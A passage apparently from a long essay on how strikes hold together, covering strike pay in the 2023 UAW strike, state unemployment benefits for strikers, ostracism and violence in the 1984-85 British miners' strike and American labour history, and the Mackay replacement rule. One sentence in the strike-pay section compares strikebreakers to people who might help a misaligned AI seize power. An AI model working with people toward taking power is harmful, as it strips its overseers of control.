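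Blackmun defended the patternmakers' rule on the narrower ground that the members had promised one another not to resign, and that each had risked his family's income because he relied on the others to keep that promise. He did not claim that everyone who gains from a strike has a duty to join it. A worker who disliked the rule could have left before the strike, and one who lost faith in the strike could have tried to persuade the others to end it. In Blackmun's view, the majority treated workers like children by refusing to let them make a binding promise.

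The majority answered by quoting the 1972 case, which held that a worker must be "free to refrain in November from the actions he endorsed in May." Their concern is easy to understand when a strike has gone on for seven months and a worker can no longer pay his rent. But the same freedom makes it riskier for the other workers to strike in May, because they know nobody has to stay on strike with them until November.

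The fair-share argument therefore supports charging non-members a fee, but not punishing them for working during a strike they never agreed to. Blackmun's argument supports punishing workers for crossing a picket line, but only if they knowingly promised not to cross and had a real chance to refuse. It would not have applied to Bester Steele or the other workers the unions had turned away.

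## Strike funds and the cost of staying out

A striker who has gone without wages from May to November may want to keep his promise but be unable to pay the rent. Money helps him in a way that the threat of a fine can't, so unions save for strike pay in advance through strike funds. In the models described earlier, strike pay made crossing less tempting and raised support for the strike. It is surprisingly hard to find out whether real strike pay works as well.

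### How a strike fund works

Members build up the fund through the dues they pay while working. The Teamsters, an American union of truck drivers and warehouse workers, set weekly strike pay at five times a member's monthly dues, with a minimum of $200, according to *UPS Strike Q&A*, a guide by TDU, a reform group within the union. A member who pays $105 a month gets $525 a week, so in twelve weeks he would take out five years' worth of dues. The fund can afford this only if most members are still working and paying in.

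Members also have to earn their strike pay. In 2023 the UAW, the American car workers' union, paid only members who were up to date with their dues, were on the active payroll when the strike began and took part in it. Delpapa's *UAW Strike Assistance Program and FAQ* lists picketing, committee work and attending lectures as ways of taking part. One local asked members to picket four hours a week and offered other tasks to those who couldn't, according to the UAW's *MDA Local 571 Strike FAQ* (2025).

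These conditions turn strike pay into a selective incentive. Workers lose it if they cross the picket line or if they stay at home and leave the picketing to others. The union also learns every week who is still on strike. Strikers spend time with the people whose respect matters in Naylor's model.

A worker who crosses the picket line can lose more in strike pay than from any other penalty. Local 571 told its members that the union could not fine them for crossing, but they would have to pay $300 to rejoin in good standing. The UAW pays strikers $100 for each weekday, so a worker who crosses gives up more than that fee in the first week.

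### The 2023 auto strike

In September 2023, the UAW struck General Motors, Ford and Stellantis (the maker of Chrysler cars) simultaneously for the first time. Seven weeks earlier, its president, Shawn Fain, had told every local in a letter, *Questions about Strike Pay* (2023), that the strike fund held about $825 million. He promised strikers $500 a week from the first week of a strike, twice what the union had paid strikers at General Motors for most of their 2019 strike.

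The three companies employed about 146,000 UAW members. Paying each of them $500 a week would have cost $73 million a week and emptied the fund in about 11 weeks. Axios (2023) reported that analysts at Evercore ISI, an investment firm, estimated 12 weeks. The fund also covered strikers' medical costs, so it would have run out sooner.

Fain called workers out on strike at selected plants instead. About 13,000 struck at first and 5,600 more joined a week later, bringing the total to about 13 percent of the union's members at the three companies, according to Fortune (2023). A later expansion raised the number of strikers to 25,000, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *UAW strike may be starting to affect Detroit's Big Three finances*.

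| Members on strike | Strike pay per week | Time to spend $825 million |
|---|---|---|
| 146,000 | $73 million | 11 weeks |
| 25,000 | $12.5 million | 66 weeks |
| 18,600 | $9.3 million | 89 weeks |
| 13,000 | $6.5 million | 127 weeks |

An employer can use the size of a strike fund to estimate how long the workers can last. Before the strike, anyone could divide $825 million by the weekly bill, and a company that expected the workers to give in once the money ran out could have planned to wait three months. The partial strike made this calculation nearly useless. Its purposes included stretching the fund and keeping the companies guessing, according to Michigan Public (2023). But the companies could keep building cars at the other plants, so the union had to choose plants whose closure would hurt them.

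The fund could also last much longer than some strikers could manage on strike pay. The best-paid assembly workers earned about $1,280 a week, as The Conversation noted, so strike pay left them about $780 short each week. Two Ford workers told Zahn (2023) that some strikers would need savings or help from relatives within weeks, and would cut back on things like dental work.

After six weeks on strike, a worker on the top rate would have lost $7,680 in wages and received $3,000 from the fund. The settlements then added roughly $100 a day for workers who had struck or been laid off because of the strike, according to Wayne State University's *UAW deals would pay workers who were on strike, laid-off*. This would have cut his loss from $4,680 to about $1,680, not counting a $5,000 bonus for ratifying the contract. The daily payment was unusual, so probably few strikers counted on it. If workers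 come to expect one, it will reward striking only when the strike succeeds, much like the penalty in Calvete and Griebeler's model.

### Does strike pay prevent crossing?

The auto strike provides little evidence about crossing picket lines, because the companies mostly let the struck assembly plants sit idle. Most of the football players held out for more than three weeks in 1987 without a strike fund, but they earned far more than car workers and many probably had savings.

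Isaac and colleagues found that 28 percent of strikes in records from the 1880s received financial help. This help significantly raised the chance of success even after they took union backing into account, but by less than the 14 percentage points they estimated for union backing itself.

The average was $649 a strike, or about $6.50 each for 100 strikers, which was a few days' pay. (If that average includes the strikes that got nothing, those that received help got about $2,300.) So little money seems unlikely to have kept many people from going back to work. Donors may have preferred strikes that already looked likely to win, or their support may have raised the strikers' spirits and worried the employer. The records can't separate these explanations.

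In the war-of-attrition model, strike pay could make a strike longer or shorter, whereas its critics say that it only makes strikes longer. It lets workers hold out longer, but it also leads the employer to give in sooner. Hutchens, Lipsky and Stern, in *Unemployment Insurance and Strikes*, likewise thought that theory could not settle how government payments affect strikes. Much of the evidence they reviewed came from case studies, but it also included a 1980 statistical study of unemployment benefit and the length of strikes in New York and Rhode Island.

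Strike length and success rates don't show how many people crossed the picket line. A better test would follow one workforce while its strike pay changed. The UAW made such a change in 2019, when more than 49,000 General Motors workers had been on strike for almost four weeks. It raised strike pay from $250 to $275 a week and let strikers take part-time jobs without losing it, as long as they did their picket duty, according to Michigan Public's *UAW boosts strike pay for GM workers as talks continue* (2019). The permission to work was probably worth more than the raise, since sixteen hours a week at $15 an hour would bring in $240, at no cost to the fund.

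### Unemployment benefit for strikers

Some American states also pay unemployment benefits to strikers. New York already did so in the early 1970s, when telephone workers collected $49 million before settling a strike in February 1972. Their employer paid for most of it through payroll taxes. New Jersey passed a law allowing strikers to collect benefits in 2018, and Washington and Oregon did the same in 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *Federal memo clarifies requirements*.

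Both newer laws took effect on January 1, 2026. Washington pays strikers for up to six weeks and Oregon for up to ten, both after a wait of at least two weeks. Oregon was the first state to include public employees. Its weekly benefits ranged from roughly $200 to $870 in March 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Oregon's Groundbreaking Unemployment Law for Striking Workers*, which predicted that the law would cause longer and more frequent strikes. Supporters expected the opposite. *Unemployment Insurance for Striking Workers*, a paper by the workers' rights group NELP, argues that some employers wait for hardship to force strikers to settle, and would bargain sooner if they knew waiting wouldn't work.

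So far the payments have been modest. Cornfield (2026) reports in *Striking workers will need to seek jobs to qualify for Washington unemployment benefits* that by August 5, Washington had paid 151 people a total of $565,714 for 741 weeks on strike. That averages about $763 a week for nearly five weeks each. The state had already paid 106 of these people by early March. *106 striking workers already using unemployment insurance benefits* (New) connects them with a strike by 168 technical staff at a hospital in Yakima, though the state would not name the employer. New, who works for a think tank that opposed the law, points out that strikers don't have to report strike pay from their union. Anyone who collected both unemployment benefits and strike pay may have lost little by striking, at least for a few weeks.

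Oregon's law had its first big test in March, when two unions representing about 2,300 employees struck at Portland Community College. Public employers there usually repay the state for every dollar of benefits, and the college had feared a bill of $1.45 million a week. It later expected to pay only about $260,000 in total (Hou, 2026, *PCC Spent $260,000 on Unemployment Benefits During Strike*). The faculty union's strike ended in the third week, just as its members could begin to claim. The timing gave the college a strong reason to settle, as the law's supporters had hoped, but it may have settled for other reasons.

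Most strikes end before anyone can claim strike pay. More than half of American strikes last no more than two days and only 14 percent last over two weeks, an economist at a pro-labour think tank told Fortune (2025). In October 2026, about 16,000 Boeing employees, most of them in Washington, were preparing for a strike that would have been a much larger test of strike funds. They approved new contracts with less than a week to go, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Boeing avoids strike as thousands of employees approve new contracts*.

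Federal rules may weaken these laws. The U.S. Department of Labor (2026), which wrote to the states in January about strikers' eligibility, holds that strikers must be actively looking for work. Washington had waived this requirement, but since late August its strikers have had to complete three job-search activities a week. They therefore picket for union strike pay while looking for other jobs to keep their state benefits. The job search can also support the strike, since a striker who finds work elsewhere can hold out longer.

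A bigger problem arises if the struck employer offers a striker the job. According to the employment law firm Littler, a striker who turns it down may have "refused work" and could lose the benefit, although each state has to judge the facts of the case. If states often decide against the striker, an employer could cut off the payments by inviting everyone back, and strikers would have a reason to cross the picket line to avoid losing a benefit meant to help them stay out.

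Strikers have sometimes got around restrictions like these. In 1972, 166 workers struck at a Dow Chemical plant in Michigan, where strikers could claim benefits only if they had found another job and been laid off from it. Most of them took temporary jobs with friendly employers, who laid them off a few days later.

### Seized funds and employers' insurance

A union with a large fund can also lose it in court. In 1901 Britain's highest court ruled that the Taff Vale Railway could sue a union over a strike, and the union had to pay £23,000 in damages. Parliament reversed the ruling five years later. In October 1984 a British court ordered the seizure of the National Union of Mineworkers' assets after the union refused to pay a £200,000 fine. The union was not giving the miners strike pay, but it needed money for everything else it did during the strike.

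Employers pool money too. From 1958 to 1978, a group of American airlines compensated one another for strikes. When a strike grounded one airline, the others carried some of its passengers and paid it the extra revenue, minus their costs. Before the 1981 baseball strike, the club owners bought about $50 million of strike insurance, and they settled shortly before it ran out.

Insurance helps an employer as strikebreakers do, by reducing its weekly losses. It also gives the employer a deadline, much as a strike fund does for the workers. The complaint that money only makes strikes longer is most plausible when both sides have funding, because then neither has much reason to give in first.

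### Crossing from need and crossing for advancement

Strike pay should work best on people who would cross only because they can't pay their bills. Suppose a household needs $900 a week and has $4,000 in savings. Without strike pay, the savings last a little over four weeks. With $500 a week in strike pay, they last ten, and if the striker also earns $250 a week from a part-time job, they last almost 27. The survey of union members described earlier suggests that many members who might cross are in this position.

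A worker who would cross the picket line to get ahead is much harder to keep on strike. If crossing gets him a post that pays $5,000 a year more for the next ten years, he gains $50,000, as much as the UAW would pay him for 100 weeks on strike. No union could match that for many people. Similarly, money might stop someone in debt from helping a misaligned AI, but it would probably not stop someone who hoped for a high position under it.

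Nor can strike pay make up for a large threatened loss, such as Tony Dorsett's annuity in the football strike.

A strike fund that keeps most workers on strike can make crossing the picket line more attractive to the rest. If a fund had kept more of TWA's senior flight attendants out, more of the desirable posts would have been open to juniors who crossed.

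## Testimony, case histories and death counts on ostracism and violence

A union that can't match the employer's money may still be able to make crossing a picket line unpleasant. Strikers have shunned people who crossed, sung about them, beaten them and sometimes killed them. Most of the evidence on how well this worked comes from memories, local histories and lists of the dead. It is less exact than the records of the football strike, but the people involved had much more to fear.

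### A name that lasts

"Scab" had been a general insult in English for about two centuries before workers used it for people who took strikers' jobs. Isaac and colleagues describe the word as part of a moral code that spread among American workers, especially after the national railroad strike of 1877. The word describes a person rather than an act, so it can outlast the strike by decades. After the British miners' strike of 1984–85, people in one mining district still said that a man's grandfather had been a scab in 1926, so nobody could expect better of the family.

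Strikers put the same idea into songs. "The Blackleg Miner," from the coalfields of north-east England, has a verse about a line stretched across the road to catch a strikebreaker by the throat. In Joe Hill's "Casey Jones, the Union Scab," from about 1911, an engine driver works through a railway strike and dies when his train crashes. He goes to heaven, breaks a strike there too, and the angels' union throws him into hell. Florence Reece wrote "Which Side Are You On?" in 1931, after deputies in Harlan County, Kentucky, had searched her home for her husband, a union organiser. In her song, nobody in the county is neutral. These songs are good evidence of what strikers wanted strikebreakers to fear, but not of what usually happened to them.

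Shunning costs a union almost nothing, because neighbours do it unpaid. It can do great harm to a strikebreaker if his neighbours know he crossed the picket line and he has to go on living among them. In a mining village, the pickets at the pit gate drank in the same club as the men who went in, and their children went to the same school. Miners also relied on their workmates for safety underground.

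Pickets who knew the workforce could treat some people who crossed the line differently from others. *Scabs, Pickets and Camaraderie* (Braber, 2025) draws on interviews with about 70 former miners from the East Midlands, which includes Nottinghamshire. One of them, a surveyor, had to work through the 1984–85 strike because of his job. Pickets tried to overturn his car the first time he drove in, but once they realised who he was, they waved him through every day.

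### The miners' strike and the missing ballot

In 1984 the British state owned the coal industry and ran it through the National Coal Board. On March 6 the Board announced that it would close 20 pits and cut 20,000 jobs. Miners in Yorkshire had already begun to walk out, and Arthur Scargill, the president of the National Union of Mineworkers (NUM), called on miners elsewhere in the country to join them. Margaret Thatcher's government had expected a strike and stockpiled at least six months' supply of coal.

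The union normally held a national ballot before a national strike. In three ballots since January 1982, the vote to strike had fallen short of the 55 percent that the rules required. This time the leaders relied on another rule, which let each area call its own strike with the national executive's approval, and hoped that one area after another would strike. "We shall not be constitutionalised out of a strike," said Mick McGahey, the vice-president. On April 19, union delegates voted 69 to 54 against holding a national ballot.

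Supporters of the decision not to hold a ballot argued that miners in safe pits had no right to vote away the jobs of miners in threatened ones. Scargill later wrote that the leaders had expected the delegates to choose a ballot and had prepared posters for a "Yes" campaign. Many working miners thought he avoided a vote because he knew he would lose it.

Nottinghamshire's miners had held their own vote in March, and about 73 percent chose to stay at work, according to the Morning Star, a left-wing daily. BBC News' *Miners' strike* reports that only about a quarter of the county's miners joined the strike, compared with 99.6 percent in South Wales. The Nottinghamshire pits were more modern, and the men's jobs seemed safer. A strike against pit closures was worth much more to a miner whose pit was on the closure list, unlike in the worked example of 100 workers, where victory was worth the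 same to everyone.

Strikers also traced Nottinghamshire's conduct to 1926, when a miners' leader named George Spencer formed a breakaway union in the county during a national coal dispute. The union lasted until 1937. Some Yorkshire pickets who arrived in March 1984 called the county "scabland." Amos (2011), in *The Nottinghamshire Miners, the UDM and the 1984-85 Miners Strike*, objects that the county's miners supported the national strikes of 1972 and 1974, and that many had moved there from Scotland and elsewhere long after 1926. He sat on a union branch committee in the year before the 1984 strike and can't remember anyone mentioning Spencer until it began.

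Amos worked at a Nottinghamshire pit for 24 years, and the union that the working miners later formed helped pay for his research, so he is hardly neutral. But the strikes of 1972 and 1974 are strong evidence against blaming an inherited habit of strikebreaking, because the county was loyal in both, after voting in a national ballot each time.

The working miners took their complaint to court, with money and advice from a wealthy supporter of Thatcher's. In September the High Court in London ruled that the union had broken its own rules by calling a national strike without a ballot, and barred it from disciplining members who crossed picket lines. A Scottish court held that the strike was lawful in Scotland, where the union had followed its rules. Six months into the strike, the union had little besides ostracism and picketing to keep its English and Welsh members from returning to work.

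Justice Blackmun's argument in the *Pattern Makers* case, that strikers may hold one another to a promise, gives the NUM little support. The Nottinghamshire miners had voted against striking and had no chance to vote in a national ballot. A striker could reply that the miners had accepted the union's rules and its delegates' decisions by joining, but the two sides disputed what those rules meant.

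### A year without strike pay

The NUM gave strikers no regular strike pay, only small sums to those who went picketing. The state still assumed they were receiving strike pay and deducted about £15 a week from their families' benefits. Yvonne Woodhead, the wife of a Nottinghamshire striker, told BBC News that her family gave up heating and television. Their children's Christmas presents came from supporters in the Soviet Union and Poland.

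The Board tried to get at least a few men back into every pit. In late summer, police began escorting small numbers of returning miners through villages where everyone had been on strike, and riots broke out at Easington in County Durham and Brampton Bierlow in Yorkshire. Two or three miners can't get a pit producing coal, so the Board wanted them mainly as an example. In Granovetter's terms, the Board was looking for the men with the lowest thresholds for going back.

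Early in November, the Board promised a Christmas bonus and holiday pay to anyone who was back at work by the 19th. This came to several hundred pounds, a large sum for a family that had gone without a wage since March. By the Board's count, several thousand men returned in some weeks of that month. The Board publicised these figures, so strikers learned how many others had given in. The union accused it of inflating the numbers.

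On February 27, 1985, the Board announced that more than half of the union's members were no longer on strike. Four days later, union delegates voted 98 to 91 to return without an agreement. At many pits the remaining strikers marched back behind their banners and brass bands. They had lost, but nobody could call them scabs because they all went back on the same morning.

The union then split. In the summer of 1984, opponents of the strike had won 27 of the 31 posts that changed hands in the Nottinghamshire union's elections, and the new leaders stopped payments to local strikers. The following year, working miners from Nottinghamshire and South Derbyshire formed the Union of Democratic Mineworkers (UDM), which the Board soon included in wage negotiations.

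The working miners did not benefit for long. One man Braber quotes remembers that the authorities had promised to look after them, and that Nottinghamshire pits started closing within 18 months. Another said the county had 36,000 miners before the strike and about 400 when he spoke. Whether these men had worked for money or on principle, they had helped the stronger side win, and it needed them much less after the strike.

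### How long people remembered

Braber's interviewers asked about the language miners used underground and did not bring up the strike, but 34 of the 70 or so interviewees raised it, or its effects on work and family, about forty years later. Nearly all the interviewees talked about the comradeship of mining, and most who discussed the strike felt that this comradeship had never fully recovered.

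Some families split permanently. One man told of a son on the picket line who spat at his father as the father walked past to work. The son later decided he had been wrong, but the two never spoke again before the father died. Another miner and his father-in-law went to the same family parties for years without speaking to each other.

Managers had to plan around these feuds. At one pit, miners refused to work with men from the other side, so management kept everyone in their previous teams. In another man's account, strikers spat on returning strikebreakers and threw buckets of urine over them at the bottom of the shaft, until most of the strikebreakers moved to pits in Nottinghamshire. When one overman, or underground supervisor, banned the word "scab," the men switched to a word like "Rupert," which everybody understood.

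The word is common in online abuse about the strike but rare in Braber's interviews, even among former strikers. She suggests that people avoid it face to face and associate it with militants. Perhaps they also avoided it because the interviewers were women from outside the industry, and a man might prefer to tell them about the comradeship.

Ostracism continued above ground too. Thirty-five years after the strike, Woodhead told BBC News that some neighbours still crossed the road when they saw her. Sue Howells, from the nearby town of Ollerton, knew of people who had shopped 12 miles from home to avoid meeting anyone from the wrong side in the supermarket. She answered "No, not now" when asked if the two sides would ever talk to each other.

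But Woodhead and Howells were both married to strikers, and the neighbours who shunned them had sided with the working miners. Woodhead once borrowed plastic cups from a school for the strikers' children. After she washed and returned them, wives of working miners threw some in the bin. Beaton's *Shifting Horizons* includes a similar story from a striker's wife who gave a New Testament to a neighbour, either a working miner or the wife of one. She found it in her front garden with insults written all over it.

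The working miners in Braber's interviews repeatedly say that Scargill denied them a vote, and rarely say that they chose money over their friends. Some add that they had no choice. One would have lost his apprenticeship by striking, and found that other miners still resented him for working decades later. The interviewees had had forty years to justify themselves and hear one another's stories, but working miners were already taking the complaint about the ballot to court in 1984.

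The project found its interviewees partly by asking miners to suggest others, so it can't show what share of miners shunned anyone. A few interviewees remembered no trouble. One said that once a man was underground you watched out for him, whatever he had done in the strike.

### Why stigma didn't stop the return

In South Wales, 93 percent of the miners were still on strike after a year without strike pay, and only about 1,400 of 21,500 had gone back. If the Board's national figure was right, roughly two thirds of the 142,000 miners who were out at the strike's height stayed out until the last week. This is far more loyalty than Olson's theory would predict, so stigma had not failed everywhere.

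Ostracism worked best where almost everyone was on strike. Many South Wales miners lived in isolated villages with no other industry, so a man who crossed the picket line had few people left to socialise with. In most of Nottinghamshire the strikers were the minority, and their neighbours disapproved of them. The Nottinghamshire case is close to the version of Naylor's social custom model in which strikebreakers approve of one another, and even a minority of them can undo a strike.

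But South Wales also had more to gain from the strike, because many of its pits were old and losing money. The two coalfields therefore differed in both interest and social pressure, and we cannot tell from the turnout how much each mattered.

Elsewhere, the union found it harder to keep men out as the strike went on, because a family's debts grew every week while the neighbours' contempt for a man who crossed the picket line stayed about the same or shrank. The first man back at Easington faced a riot, but a man who returned in February was one of thousands, and fewer strikers remained to despise him. A man who expected the strike to fail could also see that the Board would protect him afterwards, since it could move him to another pit and its supervisors could punish people for insulting him.

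The accusation also carried less weight with people who didn't accept it. A Nottinghamshire miner who believed the strike broke the union's own rules could think of himself as the loyal one, much as some Black strikebreakers thought it fair to break the strikes of unions that had shut them out. Pickets who called a whole county "scabland" weakened their own threat, because a man whom outsiders will call a scab for where he lives has less reason to avoid becoming one. One of Braber's interviewees, a Welshman who had struck in Nottinghamshire, complained that most of the Welsh, Scottish and Yorkshire miners at his pit had worked, yet the Nottinghamshire men got the blame.

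Money could also outweigh stigma. After the 1980 steel strike, many haulage firms would employ only drivers who were willing to cross picket lines. More drivers therefore crossed them in 1984, which helped keep coal moving.

Stigma alone could not have won the strike, because the government kept the power stations running all winter with its stockpiles and coal from Nottinghamshire and neighbouring areas.

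### The Sheffield attacks

Violence against people who defied a union is much older than the miners' strike. Sheffield's metal grinders, who sharpened saws and other tools, had long practised "rattening." If a man fell behind on his dues or broke a union rule, somebody would take the belt that drove his grinding wheel and keep it until he settled with the union.

Some officials went much further. In 1859 William Broadhead, who ran the saw grinders' union, paid two men to attack James Linley for taking on more apprentices than the union allowed. One of them shot Linley, who died the next year. In 1861 an explosion at another grinder's house killed a lodger, Bridget O'Rourke. In October 1866 gunpowder wrecked the home of Thomas Fearnehough, who had left Broadhead's union and was working for a firm in dispute with it.

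For years nobody would testify about such crimes. In 1867 the government set up an inquiry that promised immunity to anyone who confessed fully, and Broadhead admitted to organising a series of attacks. The inquiry found that about a dozen of the roughly sixty unions in the Sheffield area had been involved in such acts.

Fear clearly kept witnesses quiet. It probably also kept some grinders paying their dues, although a man with a missing belt had a strong reason to pay even if he feared nothing worse. Fear evidently didn't stop everyone from defying the unions, since the attacks went on for years. Most of the known victims had broken rules on membership or apprentices, so we can learn little from their cases about crossing picket lines during a strike.

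The scandal put every British union at risk, including those that had condemned the attacks. A royal commission investigated unions as a whole, and many employers hoped it would recommend suppressing them. In 1871 Parliament gave unions legal protection instead, but on the same day it passed a second Act that made ordinary picketing very hard to do lawfully. It took unions four more years to get that Act repealed.

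### Deaths in American strikes

American strikes were much bloodier. The federal government never counted the dead, so the sociologists Paul Lipold and Larry Isaac built their own list from histories and the archives of five newspapers. They found 1,160 people killed in strike violence between 1870 and 1970. Almost 400 of them died between 1877 and 1900, most of them workers.

When historians disagreed about a strike's death toll, Lipold and Isaac generally took the lower figure unless there was strong evidence for a higher one. Earlier totals for the 1892 battle at Andrew Carnegie's steelworks in Homestead, Pennsylvania, ranged from 4 to 17. Lipold and Isaac settled on 11 (three guards from the Pinkerton detective agency, six strikers and two sympathisers). Their overall total is surely too low, because some families buried their dead without an inquiry and officials sometimes hid killings.

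For 602 of the deaths between 1877 and 1947, the sources show which side the victim was on.

| Who died | Deaths | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Strikers, pickets, organisers and sympathisers | 385 | 64% |
| Strikebreakers and other non-strikers | 71 | 12% |
| Bystanders | 61 | 10% |
| Police, soldiers and other law officers | 37 | 6% |
| Company guards and hired agents | 36 | 6% |
| Company executives and public officials | 12 | 2% |

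Lipold and Isaac could identify the killers in 636 deaths. Strikers and union officials killed about 18 percent of these people. Police, troops, company guards, strikebreakers, vigilantes and others opposed to the strikers killed the rest, with police and troops responsible for most of those deaths. Judging by these figures alone, a worker would have feared joining a picket line more than crossing one.

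The counts of 385 strikers and 71 strikebreakers killed don't show which group faced the higher risk, because nobody knows how many people were in each. Rosenbloom's figure of one replacement for every nine strikers suggests that strikers greatly outnumbered strikebreakers, so a strikebreaker may have been more likely to be killed than a striker. The sources also do not identify the victim's side in nearly half of the deaths, and their records may be more complete for some kinds of victim than for others.

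Even so, killing was rare. The list for 1877 to 1947 includes 270 strikes in which someone died, out of many tens of thousands. Nobody has counted the beatings, threats and broken windows, but they were far more common than killings and must have accounted for most of whatever deterrent effect violence had.

### When strikes turned violent

Over the century as a whole, Lipold and Isaac found almost no correlation between the number of strikes in a year and the number of deaths (−0.04). Years with general strikes, in which workers across many trades stopped work together, tended to be deadlier (0.45). The correlation between strikes and deaths was positive until the 1930s and fell sharply after 1940. In the deadlier period, deaths also rose with the number of strikes over union recognition.

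Coal mining accounted for a third of the deaths, railroads for 18 percent and construction for only 1.4 percent. Lipold and Isaac suggest that employers and governments fought hardest in coal and rail because so many other industries depended on them. They also think that strikes turned violent mainly when replacement workers arrived or when an employer refused to deal with a union at all.

After 1947 strikes became more frequent, but only 31 people died in them over the next two decades or so. By then American law had given workers a way to win recognition through elections and had banned or restricted some of the tactics that employers had resisted most fiercely, such as sympathy strikes. Lipold and Isaac attribute the drop in deaths mainly to the law, but they accept that better medicine also helped, since someone who would have died of a gunshot wound in 1894 might have survived it in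 1950.

If they are right, strikers turned to force largely when they had no lawful way to make an employer bargain. That may explain the violence, but it doesn't show that it helped them. Philip Taft and Philip Ross, who surveyed American labour violence for a national commission in 1969, concluded that it had almost always harmed the union. But their evidence comes from case histories, and desperate strikers may have become violent because they were already losing.

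### Whether intimidation kept people from crossing

Violence sometimes stopped strikebreakers, at least for a time. In June 1922 a coal company near Herrin, Illinois, broke with the union and brought in strikebreakers. Company guards killed three strikers, and the next day strikers took the guards and strikebreakers prisoner. They killed 19 men, including both prisoners and company officials. The killings ended the attempt to run the mine without the union, and local juries acquitted the men who stood trial. Few strikers could expect such sympathetic juries, and the massacre horrified the rest of the country.

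More often, violence against strikebreakers or company guards led employers and the state to use greater force against the union. At Homestead, as Isaac and colleagues describe, strikers and townspeople posted lookouts on the roads, the railroads and the river, and used whistles to raise the alarm. They drove off the Pinkertons. The governor then sent thousands of militiamen, the company brought in replacements under their protection, and the union lost the strike. In Cripple Creek, Colorado, in 1904, a bomb killed 13 strikebreakers who were waiting for a train. The mine owners and the militia used the bombing as a reason to force union miners out of the district.

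The legal scholar Ahmed White nevertheless thinks only militant tactics are likely to stop an American employer from replacing strikers. In *The Crime of Staging an Effective Strike*, he points to the sit-down strikes of 1936 to 1938, in which workers occupied factories so that nobody else could run them. These strikes helped hundreds of thousands of workers to organise, but the courts refused to protect the strikers, and by the 1950s the tactic had almost disappeared. White accepts that trying to keep strikebreakers out by force is likely to end in arrests.

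The sit-down strikes are weak evidence that intimidation in particular stops strikebreaking, because an occupied factory keeps strikebreakers out whether or not they are frightened. Strikers fought to hold some of the buildings, but they did not have to follow strikebreakers home to intimidate them.

In Britain, violence sometimes gave people an excuse to do what they already wanted. The supervisors legally required in every pit belonged to a separate union. Since 1972 they had been allowed to stay at home on full pay if they met aggressive pickets, and where the strike was solid most of them did. This let them support the strike without losing pay. When the Board tried to end this arrangement in August 1984, more than 80 percent of them voted to strike, although their leaders settled before a strike began.

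Threats could also make people more determined to work. One miner whom Braber quotes said that when pickets smashed up your property, "it made you more not go on strike." He had been on strike himself, so he had little reason to make excuses for the men who worked. In Lancashire, where the Yorkshire pickets were less aggressive, many miners who had not wanted to strike refused to cross the picket line. The contrast with Nottinghamshire suggests politeness worked better, but pickets may have been politer in Lancashire because more miners there were willing to listen.

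Pickets also hurt people who had nothing to do with the dispute. A writer in The Spectator whose father worked for the Coal Board remembers wearing a pair of the Board's yellow gloves as he rode his motorbike to his job at an engineering firm. A group of strikers took him for a working miner, wrecked the motorbike and beat him up.

On November 30, 1984, David Wilkie, a taxi driver, was taking a miner to work in South Wales with a police escort when two strikers dropped a concrete block from a bridge onto the taxi and killed him. His passenger survived. Wilkie's fiancée gave birth to their child six weeks later. A jury convicted both men of murder, but an appeal court reduced the convictions to manslaughter.

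The public was already turning against the strikers. In July 1984, a few weeks after thousands of pickets and police had fought at the Orgreave coking plant in Yorkshire, a Gallup poll found that 33 percent of people sympathised mainly with the miners and 40 percent with the employers. In December, just after Wilkie's death, the figures were 26 and 51 percent. Disapproval of the miners' methods rose from 79 to 88 percent over the same period. The killing can't explain the whole change, since newspapers had revealed in October that the union had been in contact with the Libyan government.

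The strikers suffered heavily for these confrontations. Police made 11,291 arrests, mostly for breach of the peace or obstructing roads. Arrests are a poor measure of violence, however, because they also depend on how the police behaved. The trial of pickets charged with rioting at Orgreave collapsed when the police evidence proved unreliable. The University of Oxford's oral history project *The Miners’ Strike of 1984-5* notes that some of the men who lost their jobs never worked again. Phillips's *Injustice, deindustrialisation and the 1984–1985 Miners’ Strike in Scotland* finds that union officials and activists were more likely to face prosecution and dismissal in Scotland than in England and Wales.

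On this evidence, violence probably did more harm than good to most of the strikes in which it was serious. That judgment is uncertain because people who stayed at home out of fear are harder to count than arrests, deaths and poll results. The records list frightened and loyal men alike as strikers. Even the striker himself may not know which motive he had, and forty years later he has good reason to remember it as loyalty.

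Sue Howells's story shows how hard it is to classify a single case. In March 1984 a 24-year-old Yorkshire picket named David Jones died after a brick hit him at Ollerton. Howells heard the news on television, drove to the pit and told her husband that he could come home with her or go up the lane and get himself killed. They talked for hours, and he joined the strike. Fear kept him from crossing the picket line, but it was his wife's fear, caused by the death of a striker.

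## Bans on replacement workers, and machines that do strikers' work

A law against using strikebreakers applies to the employer, which is easy to find and has money to pay a fine. If the employer obeys it, picketers have no strikebreakers to turn back. Shunning and violence instead target the people who might cross the picket line, and may not deter them.

American unions have never won a law banning replacement workers. In 1934 Senator Robert Wagner began work on a bill that would have banned replacing strikers. Employers opposed it. The National Urban League also opposed it, because many unions discriminated against Black workers, who often found work as strikebreakers. The labour law Wagner got through Congress in 1935 didn't mention replacements, which left the question to the courts.

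### Permanent replacement in American law

In October 1935, operators at the Mackay Radio & Telegraph Company struck for a written contract and higher pay. In San Francisco, 60 of the 62 operators walked out, but the strike soon failed in other cities, and the company flew in 11 people from its other offices. The strikers gave up after three days. Singh and Jain (2001), in *Striker Replacements in the United States, Canada, and Mexico*, report that the company took back all but five strikers, who were among the union's most active supporters.

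In 1938 the Supreme Court ruled for the five men because the company had singled them out for their union work. But Justice Owen Roberts wrote that an employer could replace strikers to keep its business going, and did not have to dismiss the replacements when the strikers wanted to return. The Court didn't need to settle that point to decide the case, but American employers have relied on it ever since.

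The Mackay rule applies to strikes over pay and conditions. If workers strike because the employer has broken labour law, it can replace them only until the strike ends. The courts have also protected some replacement workers, unlike the immigrants whom Bergoff's agency cheated at McKees Rocks. One company promised its replacements in writing that they would keep their jobs, then let them go to make room for returning strikers. Twelve of the replacements sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court sided with them.

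Unions came close to overturning the rule in 1991, when the House of Representatives passed a bill against permanent replacement. It fell three votes short of the 60 it needed in the Senate. In 1995 President Clinton ordered the government not to do business with firms that permanently replaced strikers, but an appeals court struck the order down.

In 1981 air traffic controllers employed by the federal government went on an illegal strike. President Reagan fired more than 11,000 of them and told federal agencies not to hire them again, and their union lost its right to represent controllers. This was the most famous dismissal of American strikers, but it had nothing to do with the Mackay rule. Some commentators think the firings encouraged private employers to replace strikers permanently, as Mackay had allowed for over forty years. Singh and Jain doubt that they explain much of the decline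 in American union membership, which had begun earlier. A ban on replacements would probably not have saved the controllers' jobs, since such bans normally protect only lawful strikes.

### Strikes that unions decided not to call

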